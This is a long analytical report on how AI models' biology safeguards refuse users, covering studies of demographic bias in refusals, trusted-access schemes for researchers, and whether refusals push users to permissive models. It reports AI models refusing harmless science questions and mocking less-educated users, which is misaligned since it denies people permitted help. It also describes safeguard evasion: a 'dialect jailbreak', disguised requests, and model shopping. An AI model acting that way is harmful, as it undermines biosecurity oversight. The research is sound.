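| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

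Claude's refusals tripled for foreign users with little education, but either trait alone had little effect. The other two models showed no such increase, although all three gave less accurate answers to less educated users on at least some of the tests.

Claude refused some harmless science questions. When a user whose biography placed him in a village asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude told him this was unrelated to his interests and suggested a doctor. It gave other users the right answer. In another case, it declined because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users condescending or mocking, including some that imitated broken English. Claude answered 95.6% of SciQ questions correctly when given no user biography and 69.3%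 when the biography described a less educated Iranian.

These effects are large, but the set-up exaggerates them. Real people don't open a homework question with a paragraph about their village and their old car, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies are caricatures. They argue that the results matter anyway because chatbots now remember things about their users, so a background can build up without anyone stating it, and that argument still holds.

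Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested GPT-3.5, which anyone could then use for free. They had ChatGPT write introductions for invented users of different ages, sexes, ethnic groups and politics, and for fans of every team in American professional football. They followed each introduction with a request that the model sometimes refused, making over 225,000 requests in total. GPT-3.5 refused requests for censored information more often when they came from younger, female or Asian-American users. It also refused more often to argue for political positions the user was likely to oppose. For example, it refused to argue a conservative position for 76% of liberals but only 44% of conservatives. It refused fans of some teams, including the Los Angeles Chargers, more often whatever they asked.

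Little of this applies to biology students. The "censored" requests covered topics such as cheating in tests, which a developer might want a model to refuse. Li and colleagues also found that two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates on those requests. Each group had only five introductions, so some of the gaps between groups may come from the particular texts used. The results for school pupils are more relevant, because users presented as 13 to 17 years old got fewer stock apologies and more gentle changes of subject, which a teenager may not recognise as a refusal.

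Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on the models people were using in late 2026. The closest follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), tested two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Haq and Saldías asked the models to finish Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated the user's race or nationality, and others were just written in African American English or Singlish. Qwen refused nothing. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White. It almost never refused prompts in dialect, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

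The paper's own counts are more consistent with a mundane explanation. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright policy blocks. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which may simply reflect confusion over being given half a sentence. Gemma evaded 630 times when the user was stated to be Black, 116 times when the prompt was in African American English, and 95 times when it was in plain English with no biography. Dialect alone therefore made little difference, and the large increase came when a biography was added. The gap between Black and White biographies is still evidence of unequal treatment, but it comes from one mid-sized model and doesn't involve science questions.

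Other studies ask the model to play a person rather than serve one, so they are even weaker evidence. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared 16 open-weight models in *No for Some, Yes for Others* and found that the assigned persona mattered less as models improved. Llama 2 refused to rate offensive language up to 87% of the time, while the smallest recent Llama models almost never refused. Gemma's second generation, however, refused more than its first. The study didn't vary education. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) did, in a simulated survey on abortion. Llama 3.1-8B refused at least once for 61.2% of the characters who had not finished high school and for 4.2% of those with some college. No other model tested refused. Some of the refusal messages objected that a minor was involved, so part of the gap between education levels may reflect age.

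Researchers have better recent evidence that a user's background affects answer quality. For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens rewrote real writing requests at different levels of English and gave 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but requests with weaker vocabulary or organisation got weaker answers. Raising one aspect of the English from the worst rating to the best would improve the answer by only about 0.1 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale, though the effects of different aspects add up. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) likewise found that models' performance on reading tests varied with the education and native language of the person whose writing style the prompt imitated. A learner with poor English may get a worse answer even when no safeguard is involved.

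Fable's biology blocks came from a classifier, and the limited evidence suggests that it blocked experts more often. Unutmaz and Famulare, the two scientists who were blocked on "hello", both suspected the biology in their history or their tools. If they were right, a biology student with a year of coursework in the model's memory would meet more blocks than a stranger asking the same question. Stating a profession made little difference in the closest available test. The original RareBench prompt described the model as assisting a specialist physician, and when Okonkwo and colleagues removed that framing, Fable still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before. They didn't rerun the original wording, so even the 9.3% that changed may be chance. Giving Fable the same biology questions under different user histories would be a cheap experiment.

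### The school internet filter as a precedent

Schools had a similar debate about internet filters twenty years earlier. Under the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000, American schools and libraries that take certain federal subsidies for internet access must filter out obscene images. Critics complained that the filters also blocked health information, and researchers measured how often this happened.

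For a Kaiser Family Foundation study published in *JAMA*, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) imitated teenagers searching online. They ran 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography, sorted the results by content, and tested seven filtering products on them at different settings. Set to block only pornography, the products blocked an average of 1.4% of health sites and 87% of pornographic ones. At the strictest settings, they blocked 24% of health sites but only slightly more pornography, 91%.

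How a filter was set mattered more than its brand. The simplest reading of Fable's record is similar, since Anthropic got most of its improvement by changing what the classifier should block. Averages were misleading for the filters too. Even at the loosest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites returned by some searches about sex, such as those for condoms or safe sex, which teenagers might have particular reason to look up in private.

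The trade-off in the filter study applies less well to AI models. Letting 4% more pornography through is a minor harm, and a school can reasonably decide that the strict setting isn't worth it. A developer who believes that the last few percent of dangerous requests includes one from someone building a biological weapon will accept many more false refusals for the same gain. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many more dangerous requests the wider margin catches, because the company has not published its biology classifier's catch rate at different settings. The Kaiser researchers could buy the filters and test them on real pornography. Outsiders can easily test Fable on harmless questions, but few have a good set of dangerous ones.

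School filters and Fable's filter also affected different people. In *Fencing Out Knowledge*, a 2014 report for the American Library Association, Batch argued that schools blocked far more than the law required and that children with no internet at home suffered most, because they couldn't look things up after school as richer classmates could. With Fable, richer users got the filter and everyone else got a weaker model without it. A block in the Claude apps also usually led to an answer from Opus, while a school filter only showed a notice that the page was blocked.

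Batch's argument would apply again if a school gave its pupils a single AI tool with strict safeguards and no fallback, and some of them had no other AI tool at home. No published figures seem to show how many schools are in that position. The precedent is also of limited help on the consequences, because the Kaiser study counted blocked pages and did not track what teenagers did when they could not open a page.

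## Researchers without an institution behind them

Anthropic says the August update let most biology coursework through, but Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. To get past the block, scientists need a place in the company's trusted access programme. OpenAI runs similar schemes. Nearly all of these programmes vet organisations, which leaves out researchers without an institution that can vouch for them or pay for access. Some work at home or in a community laboratory, a shared workshop where members of the public can do biology. Others work at a university that won't buy or sign an AI contract.

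### The schemes and whom they admit

It is easy to mistake a discount for access. Some of the schemes that the two companies advertise to scientists loosen the safeguards, while others only lower the price. A biologist who wins free credits from Anthropic still runs into the same blocks as everyone else. In late November 2026 the main schemes worked like this:

| Scheme | What it changes | Who can apply | Open to individuals? |
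|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Looser safeguards on its mainline models | Organisations that do biology research | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Specialised biology models, with safeguards that depend on the tier | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | No |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Academic Plan | GPT-Rosalind, with free seats | Labs at US universities | No |
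| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Access to Mythos 5.2 | Organisations | Apparently not |
| Anthropic, Team plan for scientists | Price only | Heads of labs at universities and nonprofit institutes | No |
| Anthropic, AI for Science credits | Price only | Researchers, probably with an institution | Unclear |

No ordinary subscription, at any price, gives a person access to any of the looser models for biology. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns that buying a subscription or joining an approved workspace does not automatically give access to the model.

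GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it launched in April, when only Enterprise customers in the United States could apply. Since 11 September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply. They must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users. OpenAI assigns them to one of two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reading the literature and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. The Research tier covers what OpenAI calls frontier biology and includes the newest model. Organisations in the Discovery tier need a further review to move to Research.

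The Academic Plan is the most generous route for a small lab. The head of the lab can apply without an Enterprise agreement, and the seats are free. But OpenAI offers it only to labs at US universities. A lab in Lagos or Taipei would need an Enterprise or Business agreement, and someone authorised to represent the organisation would have to apply. Even in the United States, a university's approval does not cover all its departments, and a university email address alone is not enough to qualify.

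Anthropic's programme is younger. In August the company was setting it up with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. By 9 November it had expanded the programme, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, invites "life sciences researchers" to apply but describes those with access as "vetted organizations", so a researcher applying alone would probably fail. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, so price is not the obstacle. By default, users also have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

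Anthropic's two discount schemes are easier to get into, at least for people with an institutional post. The Team plan for scientists, which started in August, lets the head of a lab at an accredited university or nonprofit research institute add up to 25 seats. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* lists a standard seat as free for a year and a premium seat at $15 a month, instead of the usual $100. Most applications take five to seven business days. For-profit companies don't qualify, so a two-person biotech start-up pays full price.

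Under Anthropic's discounted plan, a university scientist pays $180 a year for a premium seat that normally costs $1,200. A researcher without an institution pays the normal price herself. Anthropic said when it announced the plan that neither gets a looser biology filter.

Under the terms of Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), a lab that doesn't use Claude for 90 days can lose its discount, and requests that Claude declines to process don't count as use. A biology lab could therefore lose its discount if Claude refused every question it asked in that period, though this is unlikely, since a fallback answer from Opus presumably counts.

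The AI for Science programme gives credits for larger projects. In July, Anthropic described it as a programme for researchers attached to research institutions, with a limit of $20,000, and listed that attachment among its judging criteria. By August the limit was $50,000 per project, and Anthropic wrote that "any researcher is eligible to apply". Unaffiliated researchers can evidently apply, but it is unclear whether any has ever succeeded. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and institutions* (2026) names 20 partner organisations, so more of the credits may now reach scientists through organisations. The credits do not exempt recipients from Anthropic's usage policy or give them access to non-public models.

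### What an outsider misses

Someone who can't get Mythos can still use Opus, and Anthropic's own tests disagree about how much worse that is.

One test measures whether a model can design new proteins that bind to a chosen target within 24 hours. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, and the previous Mythos scored 79.1%. By this measure, an outsider would be missing very little. The gap was much larger in the exercise with expert teams, where graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take nearly twice as long to reproduce unaided as work done with Opus 5.5. However, that result rests on people's estimates, and the scenarios were about dangerous biology, not ordinary research.

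An outsider also doesn't get Opus with the safeguards off, so her disadvantage in protein design is probably more than 2.5 points. In science generally, though, the safeguards lower performance very little. In a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The safeguards put an unaffiliated physicist at almost no disadvantage, but they do hold back an unaffiliated virologist, and the tests don't measure how much.

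### OpenAI's conditions, one at a time

OpenAI wrote that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page for a scheme open to select institutions that was still online in June 2026. Its newer scheme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, is open to more organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains both the application form and the contract that applicants must accept, so each condition can be checked against three kinds of applicant: a person working alone, a community laboratory, and a small university outside the United States.

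**Affiliation.** Applicants must prove who they are and which organisation they belong to, and the research must fit that organisation's mission. Someone working alone doesn't qualify. They could register a one-person company, which might satisfy the wording, but OpenAI would have good reason to be suspicious of a company created only for the application. A community laboratory is often a registered nonprofit and could pass. The university could also pass, even without an existing OpenAI account, because the form lets applicants without an organisation ID choose "N/A".

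The person submitting the form declares that they can sign for the organisation and have every internal approval. This may be the easiest condition for a community laboratory, where two or three directors can agree informally. At a university this is harder, because a professor generally can't commit the institution to a contract. She has to persuade a legal or research office to review an American company's terms, perhaps for her benefit alone.

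**Approved uses.** OpenAI allows many activities, including vaccine development, genomics and laboratory support, but they have to be "institutionally authorized" and described in the approved application. An institution also has to supervise any education. Universities already work this way. Members of a community laboratory tend to pick their own projects, so the laboratory would have to start approving them and telling OpenAI about them in advance.

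**Insider-risk controls.** An insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse it. OpenAI lists periodic reviews of who has access, separation of duties so that no one person controls everything, background checks where appropriate, misconduct policies, and a way to report problems, such as an anonymous line. Someone working alone has no one to share duties with and no colleagues to report misconduct. A community laboratory can review its list of users in ten minutes, but background checks on volunteers cost money and would put some of them off. A small university almost certainly has a misconduct policy but is less likely to have an insider-risk programme, which is more common at drug companies and defence contractors.

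It is hard to judge how much this matters, because OpenAI asks applicants to tick the controls that apply to them and may accept an organisation that leaves some boxes empty.

Those controls include a named lead who watches for insider threats and actively monitors how people use the programme. The organisation must also report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. A lone researcher could only name themselves as lead. At a university the job might fall to the biosafety officer. If monitoring takes two hours a week, it comes to about 100 hours a year. That is two hours per person if 50 biologists use the programme, but if only one virologist does, a university is unlikely to spend that much staff time on one person's access to a chatbot.

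Under the indemnification clause, the organisation promises to cover OpenAI's costs, including lawyers' fees, if a third party makes a claim arising from use that breaks the terms. There is no upper limit. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt, which may help some state universities but not private ones. The chance of such a claim is tiny, and a company with lawyers and insurance would sign without much worry. But a person working alone would risk her savings, and a community laboratory would risk everything it owns, which probably wouldn't be worth much to OpenAI anyway.

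OpenAI can also suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary, and it can change the terms with reasonable notice, which can be an online posting. These terms apply to everyone, but they most hurt researchers who have no other lab or contract to fall back on.

A lone researcher can't meet most of the conditions, however trustworthy she is. A community laboratory could meet more of them than one might expect if it ran itself more like a company. The small university could meet nearly all of them, but it would have to do the same work whether one person benefited or a thousand.

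### Scientists with only a personal account

On OpenAI's user forum, the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* collects complaints from people in this position. A virologist in Taiwan pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. ChatGPT refused to answer the virologist's questions about virology and pointed to trusted access. When the virologist asked OpenAI's help centre what to do, an automated system gave circular answers about setting up a workspace.

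According to the virologist, one of the refused questions was whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus replicates in them. Enteroviruses are a common group that includes the polio virus and many that cause mild illness. The question is about cell physiology, and it's hard to see how the answer would help anyone make a weapon. If the description is accurate, this is a false refusal. The virologist thinks the filter just reacted to the words "virus" and "replication". That is a guess, like those scientists made about Fable in June, and OpenAI hasn't explained the block.

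The form has an "N/A" option, so the university could probably apply without first buying an Enterprise contract. But the virologist may not have known this, and a university that won't pay for an account may be no more willing to sign an indemnity.

Others in the thread were not outsiders in the usual sense. An immunology PhD student in the United States, whose department pays for their personal account, complained of being limited in about half of their work. Another user, who only wanted spelling corrections to a finished manuscript, tried without success to register for trusted access as an individual. The person who started the thread had left Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, working overnight before a deadline in August. It stopped with a notice about biological research, and repeated the notice when asked to show whatever part of the answer was allowed. An access scheme that takes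 days to approve an application would not have helped that night, even if the user qualified.

These complaints are one-sided. Forum users choose to post because they are angry, and nobody has verified their jobs or prompts. One claims, without giving figures, that most life scientists pay for AI with personal accounts. Still, the complaints fit OpenAI's published rules, which give these people no way to get access. The evidence is decent on whether individuals can get access, but very poor on how many try.

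The PhD student proposed that OpenAI check individuals once a year, using a background check, proof that they work in biology, their publications and a questionnaire. The student had already given OpenAI proof of identity, and OpenAI verifies individuals for cybersecurity work. But the student concedes that background checks are easy mainly for US citizens, so they would do little for the virologist in Taiwan. Publication checks would favour people who have had an institution behind them at some point, and wouldn't help a self-taught researcher with a good first idea.

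### A vaccine project for Lassa fever

Lassa fever is a viral disease found in West Africa that can cause severe bleeding and death. After it resurged in Nigeria, the federal government called on researchers to develop vaccines. A scientist tried to design one with help from ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

The plan was to use reverse vaccinology, which starts from a virus's genetic sequence and uses software to predict its epitopes, the protein fragments that the immune system will recognise. The scientist wanted to choose epitopes that would work against the different strains circulating in Nigeria, then attach them to phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. This part of the work does not require growing Lassa virus.

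The scientist reports that ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and withheld information. DeepSeek gave much more help and helped design the epitopes, which are now ready to go on to phages for testing.

The story is only an anecdote, and the scientist did not include the prompts, model versions or answers, so outsiders can't tell what ChatGPT and Claude withheld. It might have been advice on picking protein fragments, in which case refusing was a serious mistake, or it might have been something about the live virus. No one knows yet whether DeepSeek's help was any good. A chatbot can produce a plausible list of epitopes that don't work, and it is hard to tell without testing them.

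Even so, the account is broadly believable. Both companies' filters deliberately cover virology, and a vaccine request that mentions a deadly virus is hard for any classifier to judge. The scientist also has a laboratory, so a lack of colleagues or training wasn't the problem. If the laboratory is in Nigeria, as the account suggests, it can't use the Academic Plan, and its access to the other schemes depends on what its university will sign.

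The scientist worries that such blocks fall hardest on people studying diseases that are endemic in poorer countries. This seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, whatever happened in this one case. → 

Few people in rich countries work on Lassa fever, and the ones who do mostly belong to large institutes that can pass the vetting.

### When the institution didn't help

Working for a well-known institution did not protect scientists from refusals in June, as Unutmaz at the Jackson Laboratory and Famulare at the Gates Foundation's modelling institute both found. Fable's classifier evaluates the text it receives, and a scientist's employer makes no difference unless Anthropic has approved the account. At launch there was no biology programme the two could have applied to.

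Unutmaz would probably qualify for the Team plan for scientists today, but it would only get him cheaper access to the same blocked model. He needs the Jackson Laboratory to apply for Mythos. Scientists at large institutes can at least ask for that, and their institutes have lawyers who regularly handle this kind of application.

### Why the companies vet

Anthropic's best argument for vetting is its September 2026 announcement that it had cut off several scientists. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on a New York Times report, describes how they hid what they were doing. One used computers in the United States and an automatically generated account to reach Claude from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties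 to civilian and military institutions. Some users disguised the purpose of their work to avoid triggering the safeguards.

In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, to study traits such as how easily it spreads and how it evades the immune system. Scientists do such research for good reasons, and Anthropic did not claim to know that anyone in this case had bad intentions. It acted because the case combined sensitive research with concealment.

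The cases show why a filter that checks one message at a time isn't enough. Someone can split a dangerous project into dozens of ordinary requests that each look like an honest biologist's work. To tell that person from an honest biologist, a company has to know who is asking and what the whole project is, and vetting provides that information.

But the cases are a weaker argument for vetting *organisations*. The people Anthropic cut off appear to have been trained scientists, and some of the platform's users had institutions behind them, so a rule that admits employees and turns away individuals might not have caught them. Anthropic caught them, apparently by looking at how they used their accounts, and it could do the same with individuals it admits.

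Honest people can show both warning signs too. A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude has to hide her location to use it. A virologist who has had three harmless questions refused will soon learn to leave out the word "virus", and Anthropic itself suggests on its help page editing a blocked message before trying again. Strict filters therefore lead honest users to behave a bit like the people Anthropic is looking for. The company presumably weighs the whole pattern of behavior and doesn't ban people for rewording a question, though it hasn't published its threshold for a ban.

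Outsiders can't check the cases either. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic's finding "met some skepticism", without naming the sceptics. It also confirms that the company now has its own laboratory and plans to run drug programmes. A critic could object that Anthropic decides which biologists may use its best model while doing biology itself. There is no evidence that its own research affects these decisions, and it would gain nothing by turning away a virologist with a personal account.

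### Weighing the two

Whether to admit individuals depends on how many honest researchers the company gains for each dangerous person it lets in. Suppose that 10,000 honest researchers and 10 malicious people want help with dual-use biology. A scheme that vets organisations admits 8,000 of the honest researchers and one of the malicious people. A scheme that also accepts individuals, after checks like those the PhD student proposed, admits 9,500 honest researchers and three malicious people.

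If accepting individuals helps 1,500 more honest researchers and lets in two more dangerous people, it is worth doing as long as the expected harm from each dangerous person is less than 750 times what each honest researcher gains. I made up these numbers to illustrate the tradeoff. Real ones don't seem to exist, since neither company has published how many applicants it turns down or why.

A developer who thinks that one of the ten could start a pandemic will refuse the trade, since no plausible gain to 1,500 scientists makes up for that. The case for accepting individuals is stronger if the model adds little to what a trained virologist can already do, and the low feasibility scores in Anthropic's own exercise are some evidence for this. The case is also stronger if the company can spot a dangerous user within days, because each mistaken admission then does less harm and the company can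 tolerate more of them.

One compromise would be to give individuals partial access. OpenAI already does something similar for organisations by putting stricter monitoring on the Discovery tier. Vetted individuals on that tier could plan experiments and analyse sequences, while OpenAI kept the Research tier for institutions.

### What earlier biosecurity rules did to research

The United States has tried vetting biologists before. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress restricted who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, which include Lassa virus. Laboratories that hold these agents must register with the government, which also checks the background of everyone with access.

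*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, PNAS, 2010) looked for damage from these laws by counting papers and authors in research on Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Despite fears of a collapse, both fields published more papers and attracted more new authors after 2002, and more organisations worked together. American scientists also wrote more Ebola papers with colleagues abroad, but international collaboration shrank in anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria.

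Each paper published took roughly two to five times as much American research funding as before. Compliance probably accounts for some of the increase, but not necessarily all. The government greatly increased biodefence spending after 2001, and a sudden rise in funding tends to go to buildings and equipment long before it produces papers.

The growth in papers offers limited reassurance about AI access, because scientists got a great deal of new money at the same time as the new rules, and the money may have hidden the harm. Nobody is paying small universities to meet OpenAI's conditions. A count of published papers also leaves out people who gave up and never published, a group that would include most unaffiliated researchers. The rise in cost is probably the better guide, because a single researcher can't absorb a doubling in overheads the way a large laboratory can.

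The select agent rules apply to people who hold the pathogen. Anyone with a computer may download the published genome of Lassa virus and look for epitopes in it, without registering or belonging to an institution. Until recently, a person could do this kind of biology independently. If the best tools for it go only to vetted organisations, computational work will start to need the institutional backing that only laboratory work with dangerous pathogens needed before.

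## The argument that refusals push users to less safeguarded tools

Scientists whom OpenAI and Anthropic turn away can still use other companies' models. The scientist designing a Lassa vaccine took the work to DeepSeek and got epitopes from it. Some critics of strict safeguards conclude from cases like this that refusals don't stop anyone and only move people to models that block less, where the company that refused can no longer see what they are doing.

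For refusals to do more harm than good in this way, four things have to be true:

1. A refused user looks for another tool, instead of rewording the question, accepting a weaker answer or giving up.
2. The other tool is less safeguarded, meaning that it blocks fewer dangerous requests. An equally strict tool from another company doesn't count.
3. The user stays with the other tool, or takes riskier questions there.
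4. The resulting loss outweighs the harm that the refusal prevented.

People who make this argument have different users in mind, and SecureBio is concerned with malicious ones. It wrote in 2026 that even the most robust safeguards "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. In *BioTIER*, the research paper behind that statement, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) use the term "model shopping" for looking for a capable model that will answer, which takes no technical skill beyond knowing which models exist. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, likewise treats the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign that safeguards under a developer's control have limits.

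The argument about honest users comes mostly from scientists' complaints. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who uses AI for bioengineering and described his daily experience in May 2026 as "one of frustration". LatchBio, whose platform runs AI agents on biology tasks, adds that refusals reduce trust in AI tools. Neither claims that scientists are leaving for riskier models, though readers could easily draw that conclusion.

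Malicious and honest users have to be considered separately, because finding help elsewhere reduces the benefit of refusing a malicious user but also reduces the harm of refusing an honest one.

They also lead to different remedies. Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum set of dangerous questions that every model refuses, so that a malicious person gains nothing by switching models. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from the weeks when Fable was offline, an anonymous biologist imagines every future model having Fable's launch safeguards, so that nobody could ask any of them about a personal health problem or undergraduate coursework. The differences in what models refuse, which worry SecureBio, also let honest users switch models when a bad filter blocks them.

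### Looking for another tool

Some users try another tool after a refusal. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher who often runs into refusals from Claude reports that open-weight models consistently answer the same kinds of question. NDTV Profit reported in July that some users were threatening to cancel their subscriptions over Fable's filters, but those threats don't show that they left.

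### Whether the other tool blocks less

*RefusalBench*, a test from May 2026, is the best evidence on how differently models treat the same biology prompts. It gave 19 models 141 prompts about designing proteins on a computer. The prompts come in 47 sets of three, and within each set only the target changes, so any difference in refusals should come from the target. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human growth-factor receptor (classed as benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) or a toxin from *Staphylococcus* (dual-use). Each model received each prompt five times, and a panel of other AI models judged whether it had refused.

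Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These rates exclude answers that were only partly helpful.

| Company | Model | Refused, harmless targets | Refused, dual-use targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Anthropic | Four Claude models, average | 43.8% | 100% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
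| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M2.7 | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% |
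| DeepSeek | R1 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral | Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of the time on harmless targets, compared with 12.9% for other companies' models. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 account for most of the refusals in the second group, and the other 13 models average about 1.6%. A researcher whom Claude refused over a human protein could have got an answer from most other companies' models.

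Whether she would have ended up on a less safeguarded tool depends on how often the new model refused dual-use prompts, shown in the last column. If she left Claude Opus 4.7, which refused 76.6% of the harmless prompts, for Grok 4.20, she would see almost no false refusals. But Grok still refused four in five of the dual-use prompts, so she would mostly be changing companies, not moving to a less safeguarded tool. If she switched to DeepSeek V3.2 or Amazon's Nova Pro, she would be using a model that answered nearly every prompt.

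*RefusalBench* also included 15 prompts that openly asked for harmful results and gave no research purpose. The Claude models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 refused all of these every time, while Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. A malicious user could therefore avoid nearly all of these refusals by switching from the first group of models to the second.

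A low refusal rate can exaggerate how freely a model helps. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts, but it gave another 64% partial answers that left things out or added explicit caveats. Nobody has checked how useful those partial answers would be to someone with bad intentions. When the testers added an instruction to decline anything that might help someone make a harmful agent, some of the permissive models became far stricter, so an app built on one of them may refuse more often than the rates in the table.

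Some of the less safeguarded tools are American. Llama 3.3 and Nova Pro refused almost nothing, while Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused more than any American one. *RefusalBench* compared refusals on harmless targets between American and Asian models and found no significant difference (p = 0.393). *RefusalBench* acknowledges that the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, because there were only six Asian models and a few of the American ones were very strict. The sample included only one European model.

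One result gives the argument some support. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals on harmless targets rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while refusals on dual-use targets were already at 100%. On this test, Anthropic gave honest researchers much more reason to leave and gained almost no protection against misuse.

Marshall and colleagues tested more directly whether models answer dangerous questions. Besides its harmless questions, BioTIER has 398 prompts that a model should refuse when an ordinary user asks. Between April and July 2026, they gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. The strictest open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%, so every open-weight model they tested answered more than half of the dangerous prompts.

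Users had little need to try several models, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts. Adding five more models raised the total to only 388. Four leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, together answered only around 60% in July. Every prompt Opus answered was also answered by at least one of the other three.

BioTIER's graders recorded whether a model supplied what the prompt asked for but did not check whether the answer was right, so Marshall and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on the information people can get. Also, 149 of the 398 prompts concern dual-use research that the team would let verified scientists ask about. A verified virologist who moves to a permissive model for answers to those prompts gets information that SecureBio's own researchers think she should have.

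One test isn't enough to call a model strict or permissive. Kimi K2.6 was the strictest model in *RefusalBench*, but it refused under 30% of the prompts in BioTIER, which were mostly more dangerous. The difference may come from the kind of task, since one test uses requests for protein designs and the other uses questions. It may also come from how the model was accessed, because companies that host a model can add their own filters.

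Being strict also doesn't guarantee that a model catches a careful malicious user. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software, all built on closed American models. The agents were given 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. One invented task asked for help producing a protein that the sequence file showed to be toxic.

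These combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine work more often than hazardous work. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which seemed to react to words such as "pathogen" in the request and to miss what was in the files. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Honest users who write plainly may therefore be more likely to need another tool than malicious users who know enough to hide the hazard.

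### What it costs to switch

An honest user who switches pays in accuracy, hardware or privacy, depending on how she does it.

SecureBio puts the lead of closed models over open-weight ones at around four months, citing Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The figure measures general ability, so a model could match the leaders in programming and still be well behind them in virology. The lag also changes, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers see China's embrace of open-weight models as closing the capability gap with the United States.

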